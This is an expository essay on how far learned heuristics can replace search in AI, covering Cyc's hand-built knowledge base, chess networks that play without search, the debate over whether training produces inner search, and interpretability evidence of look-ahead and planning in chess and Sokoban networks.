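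The breadth hypothesis is close to the claim that a large enough bundle of overlapping heuristics would produce general intelligence. If it is right, unfamiliar problems are no longer especially difficult once a system knows enough, because some of its knowledge will always be relevant enough to help. Lenat and Feigenbaum treated the hypothesis as an empirical claim and expected a qualitative improvement in ability past a certain threshold. According to the essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that Cyc, given enough knowledge, would start learning for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

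By 1995 the Cyc team had spent 100 person-years writing about a million statements by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Most of these entries are better thought of as assertions than as heuristics in the sense used for AM, since a statement like "Paris is in France" doesn't recommend a course of action.

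A program with a store of facts also needs a way to reason from them. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences. If 50 statements could be applied at each step of an argument, there would be 50<sup>6</sup>, or about 16 billion, possible six-step arguments, and adding knowledge would increase that number. General logical inference over a large knowledge base was far too slow for most questions.

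Cyc's engineers therefore added special-purpose reasoners, each a fast method for one kind of question. To show that a particular spaniel is an animal, a general prover might chain through separate rules about spaniels, dogs and mammals, while a reasoner for categories follows links up a stored hierarchy. When Cyc was slow on a type of problem, the engineers could look for a shortcut and write another module. Cyc eventually had more than a thousand of these modules and used general inference only as a last resort. This is Newell's trade-off between preparation and deliberation, with people doing the preparation. Knowledge alone had not removed the need for search, and the team could reduce it only for one kind of problem at a time.

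### What Cyc achieved

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had already objected to the plan in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He accused Lenat and Feigenbaum of going straight from the broad intuition that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge to the details of a database, without a theory of what knowledge or meaning is. In his view, what a statement means depends on the situation and on what someone is doing with it. For example, "The shop is nearby" is true for a driver but false for someone on crutches. People judge this by being in the situation, often without stating any rule, and a bigger encyclopedia wouldn't supply that ability.

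Lenat could answer that the context can be written down too, and Cyc eventually divided its knowledge into separate contexts with different assumptions. Smith would presumably reply that something still has to recognise which context applies. His objection is therefore strongest against knowledge written as sentences. It is weaker against heuristics that a person or a network acquires through use, because these can respond to features of a situation that nobody has put into words.

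Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request for patients who had developed bacteria after a certain heart procedure, and the system was meant to return suitable candidates with its reasoning for each. This is useful, and the explanations are an advantage of explicit rules. But staff had to add new medical knowledge and build a new interface for the project, so it is poor evidence of general intelligence.

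In the most thorough recent history of the project, Liu concludes that Cyc failed. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in the system. He also argues that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that developed Cyc, made matters worse. Because outsiders could rarely test Cyc, it may have had abilities that they never saw. Still, if Cyc could read and learn for itself, Cycorp would have had good reason to demonstrate it publicly.

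### The part that handwriting played

Some of these failures come from the decision to write the rules by hand. The 1995 figures imply about 10,000 statements per person-year, and Liu's totals imply about 15,000. The two counts may not cover the same things, but they show no sign of the takeoff Lenat expected, in which Cyc would do most of the work itself. Writing rules by hand also limits the knowledge to what people can put into words. A person can write in a few seconds that noses are usually visible, but nobody has written rules that recognise a nose in a photograph as reliably as a child does. Neural networks learn to recognise noses from examples, and they can learn heuristics for arithmetic in the same way. Cyc's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a large stock of learned heuristics could do.

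Other difficulties would remain no matter who or what wrote the rules. AM's heuristics lost their value as it moved into new areas, and learned rules can too, because they are also compiled from past cases. Combining many pieces of knowledge takes search unless a shortcut already exists for that combination, and in Cyc an engineer usually found the shortcut. Adding rules makes it more likely that one will apply to a new problem, but it also increases the number of ways to combine them.

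## Chess networks that choose a move without search

Cyc's engineers wrote their shortcuts by hand, one kind of problem at a time. In chess, a neural network can learn shortcuts from an engine that has already searched for good moves. Researchers can then have the network play without search and measure how close it comes to the engine's strength.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to choose chess moves without search. They downloaded 10 million human games from Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, for 50 milliseconds and recorded its score for the move. They published the resulting 15.3 billion scored moves as ChessBench.

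Stockfish expresses its verdicts in hundredths of a pawn. The team turned each one into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess,

win % = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368*c*</sup>),

where *c* is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Being one pawn ahead is worth 59%, and being three pawns ahead is worth 75%. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin for each move. The network receives a 77-character description of the board and a code for one move, and it outputs a probability for every bin. The average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities, is the move's score.

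The program scores each legal move once, usually about 30 moves, and plays the one with the highest score. It never calculates the opponent's replies.

### Is scoring every move a search?

Strictly speaking, the program does search, because it compares all its legal moves before choosing one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a similar method as emulating "a search of depth 1". The program does not look more than one move ahead.

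A policy network comes closer to using no search, because it turns a position into move probabilities in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues trained one using only the move Stockfish ranked best in each position. With the same number of training examples, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network that scored every move.

On the Elo scale, only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

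1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. So the policy network would score about 19% against the other one. The team's main explanation is that its training examples contained less information. Stockfish's favourite move gives no clue about whether the second-best move was nearly as good or a disaster. The result therefore doesn't show that comparing moves was worth 250 points.

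### Strength against people and programs

The team's largest network has 270 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 games against people in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the complete winning sequence.

However, the same network had a rating of only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. A player would score about 3% against an opponent rated 596 points higher on the same scale.

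Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Programs play on in hopeless positions where people usually resign, and this network is surprisingly bad at finishing won games. People and programs also seldom play each other on Lichess, so the same rating may not reflect the same strength in both groups. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do. The team didn't measure how much each reason contributes.

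The team describes 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't establish this, since online blitz ratings are well above ratings from over-the-board games and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. Blitz also gives human opponents very little time to calculate, which presumably helps a network that plays without search. Outside online blitz, the three researchers know of only five games against humans, all against one player rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, won all five without search. That is impressive, but the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500.

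### Memory and resemblance

Memorisation can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. Even if the network solved all of those from memory, it must have solved about 95% of the rest. In ordinary test games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in the training data, but most of these came from early in the game, where people repeat popular openings.

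The team also removed duplicates from the training data. When they instead let common positions recur as often as they do in real games, a small network's accuracy on puzzles fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, so the network evidently learned far more from varied positions than from repeated ones.

A network can generalise to new positions but still depend on their resemblance to positions it was trained on. To test this, the team had their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, play Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. Its rating against chess programs fell from 2054 to 1539, a drop large enough that a player who had been scoring 50% against an opponent would score about 5%. The rules for moving pieces are the same except for castling, so most of what the network had learned about chess should still have applied.

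This is some of the best evidence in chess about unfamiliar problems, and it counts against heuristics. But it comes from the smallest network, and the team didn't give a searching program the same test. Modern engines also rely on learned judgements of positions, so they might lose some strength too.

### The same networks with and without search

A cleaner way to measure the value of search is to switch it off in a program that normally searches. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament in which every pair of players met 400 times. Both programs have a policy network and a value network, which estimates how good a position is. In normal play, these networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 400 simulations per move in the tournament.

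| How the program chose its move | Leela Chess Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 2292 | 1777 |
| Value network alone, applied after each legal move | 2418 | 1992 |
| 400 simulations | 2858 | 2470 |

Leela's policy network is 566 Elo points behind the full program, so it would score about 1/(1 + 10<sup>566/400</sup>), or 4%, against it. Leela's value network would score about 7%. AlphaZero's policy and value networks would score about 2% and 6% against the full AlphaZero.

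The 270-million-parameter network rated 2299 in this tournament, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had scored its training moves. With that gap, it would score about 8% against Stockfish. A larger network might do better. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and the next doubling added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, matching Stockfish's rating would take about ten more, or some 280 billion parameters. But the margins of error are too wide to rely on that extrapolation, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether size alone would be enough. They also tried adding layers, which allows more calculation steps in sequence, while keeping the total number of parameters fixed. The benefit stopped at around 16 layers.

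In the table, Leela's value network alone is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations, close enough to score 43% against it. So good heuristics can replace a lot of search, as we would expect from Newell's trade-off between preparation and deliberation. But adding search to the better heuristics again produces a much stronger player.

Designers built these networks to guide a search, so it may be unfair to judge them by how well they play alone. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often the search will visit each move, and the most visited move isn't always the best one for a player that can't check it. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by training a newer Leela network on games it played against itself without search, using only the results. Their best version gained about 17 points, give or take 8. The extra training was short and more might add to the gain,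 but 17 points is a small fraction of what search adds.

In Go, the network is far weaker without search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by having the network of AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, play whichever move it rated most probable. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds to search before each move, had 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Elo predictions are unreliable over such a large gap, but the full program is clearly far stronger.

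Even so, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search, ran on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. In about two years, DeepMind had gone from needing a large search to reach that level to playing nearly as well with one network and no search. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, found that doubling the simulations per move still made its final network about 200 points stronger.

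### The search done before the game

These networks choose quickly because they were trained on the results of earlier searches. For ChessBench, Stockfish scored 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, which would take about 24 years on a single processor. With around 30 legal moves in a position, it spent about 1.5 seconds per position, so the total is equivalent to searching about 510 million positions in full. By the break-even rule for heuristics, the network would have to choose about 520 million moves to save as much computing time as the labelling alone used, and its moves would still be worse than Stockfish's.

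That figure leaves out some earlier search. People played the 10 million games and presumably looked ahead in many of them. Stockfish also judges positions with a small network that its developers trained on evaluations from an earlier version of Stockfish.

Leela's networks learned from even more search. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself, each with roughly 200 positions. That version examined 600 possibilities before every move, or about 60 trillion in total.

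For each move of a practice game, AlphaGo Zero used its current network to guide a search, which usually found better moves than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next round of searches stronger. In a first run lasting three days, the program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, or about 1.6 trillion simulations if a game lasted 200 moves.

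Using more search to prepare training examples doesn't always produce better heuristics. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish half a second for each move, ten times the usual limit, a small network trained on the results solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% at the usual limit. Because the quality of the examples made so little difference, the network seems to have been limited by what it could learn from them, and a larger one might have benefited.

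### Why the networks fail

The network's trouble with won positions comes mostly from its training labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the team recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. Training therefore did not favor quick mates over slow ones. In one game, a small version of the network could have mated in three moves but gave a different check that led to mate in five. It might switch plans again on the next move, since it keeps no record of its previous choices. Games sometimes continued this way until the network drew or even lost from an overwhelming position.

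Labels that gave quicker mates a higher score would probably fix much of this. Look-ahead would also fix it, since a program that searched three moves ahead would find the mate. The team instead used Stockfish again. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's ratings confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The program that played on Lichess therefore apparently used some search, but only when it had practically won.

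The network also can't detect repeated positions, because its input is only the current position. This matters because a game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The team added a simple check that assigns a value of 50% to any move that would complete a third repetition. Including earlier positions in the input, as Leela's networks do, would be a better solution. But a player also has to notice when an opponent is about to force a repetition, which the team's check can't do. That takes look-ahead or a heuristic that can substitute for it.

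The tactical slips look more like a real result of playing without search. Ruoss and colleagues asked several players, all national masters or better, to review the network's games. They found that it played aggressively and tended to sacrifice pieces, and they could attribute most of its losses to programs to a single blunder in each game. In one game, the network captured a pawn at the edge of the board with a bishop. Its opponent pushed another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat, and won the bishop. In another game, the network made a capture that Stockfish rated as bad, and by its next turn the network's own scores agreed with Stockfish's. The network had enough chess knowledge to recognise the mistake, but only once the resulting position was on the board.

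Miłosz and colleagues measured how this weakness grows with the length of the calculation. They gave the newer Leela network positions with a forced mate in one to five moves and required it to get every move right. They also gave it the true history of each game, so missing history can't explain its errors.

| Moves to mate | Puzzles solved | Rough chance of finding the first move |
|---|---|---|
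| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to make a mistake, so its success rate is bound to fall somewhat. To account for this, the last column divides each success rate by the one above it. The result estimates how often the network finds the first move, assuming that the rest of the puzzle is then as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter. By this estimate, the first move still gets much harder to find as puzzles get longer. Training on self-play without search raised the success rate for mates in four from 77% to about 81%, which suggests that better training can remove some of these errors but not most of them.

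When the network plays a wrong move, it has usually ranked a correct one close behind. On a set of 100,000 puzzles, it played a wrong move in 6,840 positions. It ranked a correct move second in 71% of those, and in its top five in all but 186, or about 97%. A fairly small search probably helps these networks so much in large part because the heuristics have already narrowed the choice to a few candidates, which the search can then check.

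Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. They attribute the drop to the narrow training, since puzzle positions differ from those the network reaches in its own games. So a high puzzle score is weak evidence of general strength even within chess, and improving one set of heuristics can damage others.

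Search can also misjudge positions that a network evaluates correctly. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers later gave the position to their network, running it without search. It put the chance of a draw at 76% and strongly favoured the only move that held the position. Stockfish had examined 11 billion possibilities and still evaluated the game as easily won, and its evaluation stayed winning for more than 100 moves. A program that relies on calculation alone has to rule out every way of making progress to establish that a fortress holds, whereas a network can recognise the pattern. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such positions arise.

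### Has the gap narrowed?

Networks without search have become stronger and need less computation since Ruoss and colleagues' work. Monroe and Chalmers adapted the transformer to the geometry of a chessboard, where a bishop in one corner can affect the opposite corner more than the square next to it. Their policy network rated 2347, against 2299 for DeepMind's largest, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), presents the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied. That network rated 2374 when it chose a move in one pass and 2466 when it scored the position after every legal move. Both projects tied their ratings to DeepMind's 2299, so the figures are roughly comparable.

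Better networks also improve play with search. Monroe and colleagues compared their network with an older Leela network, with and without search. Without search, the new network was 278 or 298 rating points stronger, depending on how it chose its moves. Inside the full Leela engine, which searches, it added just over 100 points. On these figures, the gap between playing with and without search has shrunk, perhaps by nearly 200 points. But top engines draw a large share of their games, which reduces the rating differences between them, so some of that narrowing may be an artefact of the rating scale.

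The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, taken from an April 2026 list of computer engines. Those ratings are on a different scale from the 2466 rating, so they can't be compared with it directly.

Ratings on any scale also depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested DeepMind's three networks against Stockfish and rated the smallest at 2403, nearly 400 points above its rating in the original tournament. It also rated the middle network (2584) above the largest (2505), the reverse of DeepMind's order.

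The same tests included ChessLFM, a much weaker network that can play with or without a shallow search. Searching to a depth of three raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but made it take about 30 times as long per move. Three networks that never search scored over 90% against it when it played without search, and between 48% and 60% when it searched. Two of the three still came out ahead, so better heuristics can beat worse ones with search added, at least when the search is small.

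Some designers have tried to get the benefits of look-ahead without running a separate search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, a network that predicts future moves and positions as part of choosing its next move. It arguably looks ahead, even though no outside program explores a tree. Leela's networks may do something similar, although nobody designed them to.

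## Planning found inside networks that were given no search

Leela's policy network might rely entirely on pattern recognition, or it might have learned some look-ahead in training. If it looks ahead internally, its strength without external search is weaker evidence of what heuristics alone can do.

### Would training produce a search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network could learn to search without being given a search procedure, because such a procedure takes less space than a store of good moves. They add that a network that searches needs less knowledge in advance, because it can wait until it faces a situation to work out which features matter.

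Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent is the standard training method, which makes small changes to a network to reduce its error. Vendrov thought the compactness argument relied on a programmer's idea of simplicity, the length of the program. The shortest program for a task is often a search, but it can be impractically slow. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It takes only a few lines of code, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

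Engineers fix how much calculation a network can do before they train it. Vendrov imagined at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications in each. Training then adjusts the network's settings to get the best results within that limit, and any calculation used to compare candidates can't be used to apply better rules. He thought the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He made an exception for environments such as random mazes, which may have too few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

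John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that training favours compactness even if nobody builds in a preference for it. Suppose a network has 100 on-off settings. If one behaviour depends on 40 of them, the other 60 can take any value, so 2<sup>60</sup> versions of the network have that behaviour. If another behaviour depends on 60 settings, only 2<sup>40</sup> versions have it. The compact behaviour is about a million times more common, so training is more likely to find it. Vendrov doubted that this applies to real networks, because gradient descent seems to favour functions that are small in a mathematical sense, and those functions may not have short descriptions.

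Wentworth also argued that search is easier to reuse than Vendrov's picture suggests. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, and the same procedure works for both problems if it accepts any start and destination. One reusable procedure takes less space than a separate solver for every part of the journey. Heuristics can be reusable too. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, and general methods, such as ignoring some constraints at first, can produce new heuristics.

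Vendrov and Wentworth also meant different things by "search". Vendrov meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth meant any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it, however few candidates it examines. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A network could represent its own future moves without comparing alternatives, which would be look-ahead but not search in either sense.

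Vendrov was unsure whether AlphaZero's policy network searched. He expected that it didn't, but noted that it had been trained to imitate the results of a search. Researchers have since looked inside Leela's policy network, which is the same kind of system.

### Swapping parts between two positions

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network. The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates these numbers and passes information between squares. The team suspected that the network stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

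They tested this on chess puzzles with one winning line. In their example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The team's main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that turned the winning move into a bad one, and ran the network on both boards. Then they ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the network much less likely to choose the winning move, the original activations must have contained information it needed.

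Replacing the layer 10 activations for the third move's landing square reduced the probability of the correct move, on average by enough to turn 50% into 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, would on average have turned 50% into only about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it alone to zero sharply reduced the probability of the correct move in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts of the network follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the information that the rook-like parts carried away from its landing square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this kind of blocking reduced the correct move's probability by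 at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It identified that move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings. The probe started from the first move's landing square, which the network outputs. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

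### How selective the puzzles were

The 92% figure comes from a filtered set of puzzles, so it doesn't mean that Leela looks ahead in 92% of positions. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that Leela itself failed to solve, since there is no reason to expect a network that chooses the wrong move to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

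This was a sensible way to test for look-ahead, because easy positions may not need any, but it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The team also chose changes to the board that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. That helped them isolate whatever Leela did better, but it also means the size of the effects is a poor guide to how Leela usually works.

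The filtering also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before the filtering. The results were weaker in puzzles where the two landing squares differed, so some of the parts the team found may be specialised for sacrifices.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth. A probe could still extract some information about where the seventh move would land, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit. The effect of future moves also depended heavily on the pattern of landing squares and on whether the line ended in checkmate.

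Cruz acknowledges that we can't tell from such results whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A player who has seen many similar sacrifices might recall the whole combination, including the final rook move, without working anything out. A network that had stored combinations this way would also contain readable information about future moves, and removing that information would also damage its play.

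Some details make pure recall less likely. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth move, and it responds to similar patterns of landing squares whether they occur early or late in the line. This looks more like a reusable operation than a separate memory for each combination. A better test, which Cruz suggests as future work, would use positions or rules unlike those in training.

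Cruz tested whether the network compares different lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. He used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

The probabilities add up to 100%, so weakening one of two favourites strengthens the other. The network may score each move separately and play the one with the higher score. Even so, if each score depends partly on what happens two moves later, this is a small search, because the network chooses between two candidates by evaluating their consequences. But Cruz picked these puzzles because the network was evenly split, so we don't know how often it compares lines this way or how many it can handle.

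### When the network finds the move and rejects it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. On their rating scale, its strength rose from 1117 after the twelfth layer to 2268 after the fifteenth, which means that much of its skill appears only at the end. But in some puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after an earlier layer and then ranked another move above it.

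Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% ended in checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to work, since a probe could identify the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy and patching gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

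Most of the rejected moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers had learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

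That number probably overstates how much of the look-ahead the team recovered. Chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making a network play less cautiously should improve its score even if it doesn't look ahead. In a more general set of puzzles, the same adjustment also solved about a third of those the network had not solved after any layer. Still, the team had separate evidence that look-ahead was supporting the correct move. When they cut the connection between the landing squares of the third and first moves, the correct move lost first place in 30% of the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the next-to-last layer had ranked that move first.

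Training can't have taught the network to avoid these solutions. The search that produces Leela's training examples favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Look-ahead therefore seems to be one influence on the network's choice, and ordinary heuristics can outweigh it. An outside search can correct the mistake by following the sacrifice far enough to show that it works.

### Pushing boxes with a small network

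Leela's training examples came from a search, so its look-ahead may imitate that search. Researchers have found clearer evidence of planning in networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without any search to imitate.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make a level impossible. Deciding whether an arbitrary level has a solution is at least as hard as satisfiability, although the levels in these experiments were small, with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

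The network uses a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. It keeps an internal grid that matches the level square by square. Three layers update the grid, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 1% as many as the Leela network.

During training, the network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step. It was not given a simulator or a procedure for comparing moves, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which is one sign of search.

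In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probe correctly predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, half of the levels in the training set can be solved in 30 steps or fewer.

A prediction this far ahead might still not affect what the network does. The same team trained another probe to predict the player's path, and it was fairly accurate. But when they changed the activations it relied on, the player's next move changed to match only 7% of the time. Changing the activations that represented a box's path worked 49% of the time. When they tried every alternative direction except pushes into an obvious dead end, at least one worked 82.5% of the time. The network therefore seems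 to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

### Giving the network a different plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They studied another DRC network on levels they designed with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They altered its activations to mark the short route as unused, and to point the player or a box towards the start of the long route.

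At the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, and the network pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of a similar size produced the long route in 28% and 4% of trials, respectively. This is more specific evidence than the patching results for Leela, because the team inserted a different plan and the network carried it out. Removing important information, by contrast, can damage a network however it works. In the published examples, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route.

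The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, it starts planning a direct path for a box, meets an obstacle and replaces the path with a longer one. In another, it changes which box should go to which target. They also saw paths growing forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, in which a solver works from both ends of a problem and tries to join the two halves. At this stage, the comparison rested on the researchers' interpretation of examples.

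### Walking in circles to gain time

At the start of a level, the DRC network sometimes moves the player in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these detours give the network time to improve its plan, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1 and the level is unchanged when the player returns.

When one of these circles began, the network's plan was usually worse than at comparable moments in other levels, scoring 51 out of 100 for agreement with the network's later actions, compared with 68. The score improved about 60% faster per step during the circle than at other times. The team could also make the network wait by showing it the same picture repeatedly without moving the player. Six such steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the team replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the player followed the same path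 for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

In another experiment, networks were trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty. They stood still more and walked in circles less, but the total number of steps spent on both stayed about the same. A few circles may still be accidents, but most are hard to explain that way.

Giving the network six waiting steps increased the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. Some of the improvement came from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it placed the first box on a target about four steps too soon when it didn't wait, which could block the others.

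Extra time can help a system that doesn't compare options, just as it helps a child doing long multiplication. Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside the network for an estimate of how good each plan was and didn't find one. The benefit of extra time also didn't correlate with how many positions a standard search program had to examine. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan instead of generating several and choosing the best.

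### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this picture in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by studying the network's weights, which determine how its activations change. They found that parts of the internal grid directly represent planned moves. For example, a high number on a square in a "push right" layer means the network plans to push a box right from there. When they erased the stored contents of these parts at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the remaining parts.

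The network begins by marking possible moves next to the boxes and targets. It then extends each path using a small set of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, these weights make the network likely to plan the same push from the next square. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. The weights for turning are weaker, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight ahead.

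Obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that leads to a wall and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow in its place. If two paths need to push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, until one became slightly stronger and the other disappeared. When the researchers removed the weights through which the routes suppressed each other, both stayed active.

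This fits the usual definition of search reasonably well, because the network generates partial routes, rejects those that fail and chooses among the rest. This process may also explain why the earlier study found no separate estimate of each plan's value. The network seems to pick whichever path connects to its target first, and shorter paths usually connect sooner, so it doesn't need to calculate and compare their lengths.

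Each of these weights works much like a heuristic. A rule such as "if the box goes right here, it probably goes right from the next square too" doesn't compare options or use information about the rest of the level. The network searches by applying many such rules repeatedly, at every square at once. A system built from simple heuristics can therefore perform a search if it can apply them to its own intermediate results.

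The finding doesn't refute Vendrov, since Sokoban levels are close to the random mazes he treated as an exception. It also gives some support to the compactness argument, because the network uses the same few weights on every square, without storing a separate response for each level. But its designers required this weight sharing, so that form of compactness didn't come from training.

### Larger levels and other goals

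If the network had only stored solutions, it should fail on levels much larger than those in training. The original network only worked on one size of level, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage to test this. They didn't retrain the part that does the planning. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes.

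The team also built long zigzag corridors that required no difficult choices. The network solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however much time it had. In the later study, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. So at least part of the problem with large levels was that long paths faded before the network could complete them.

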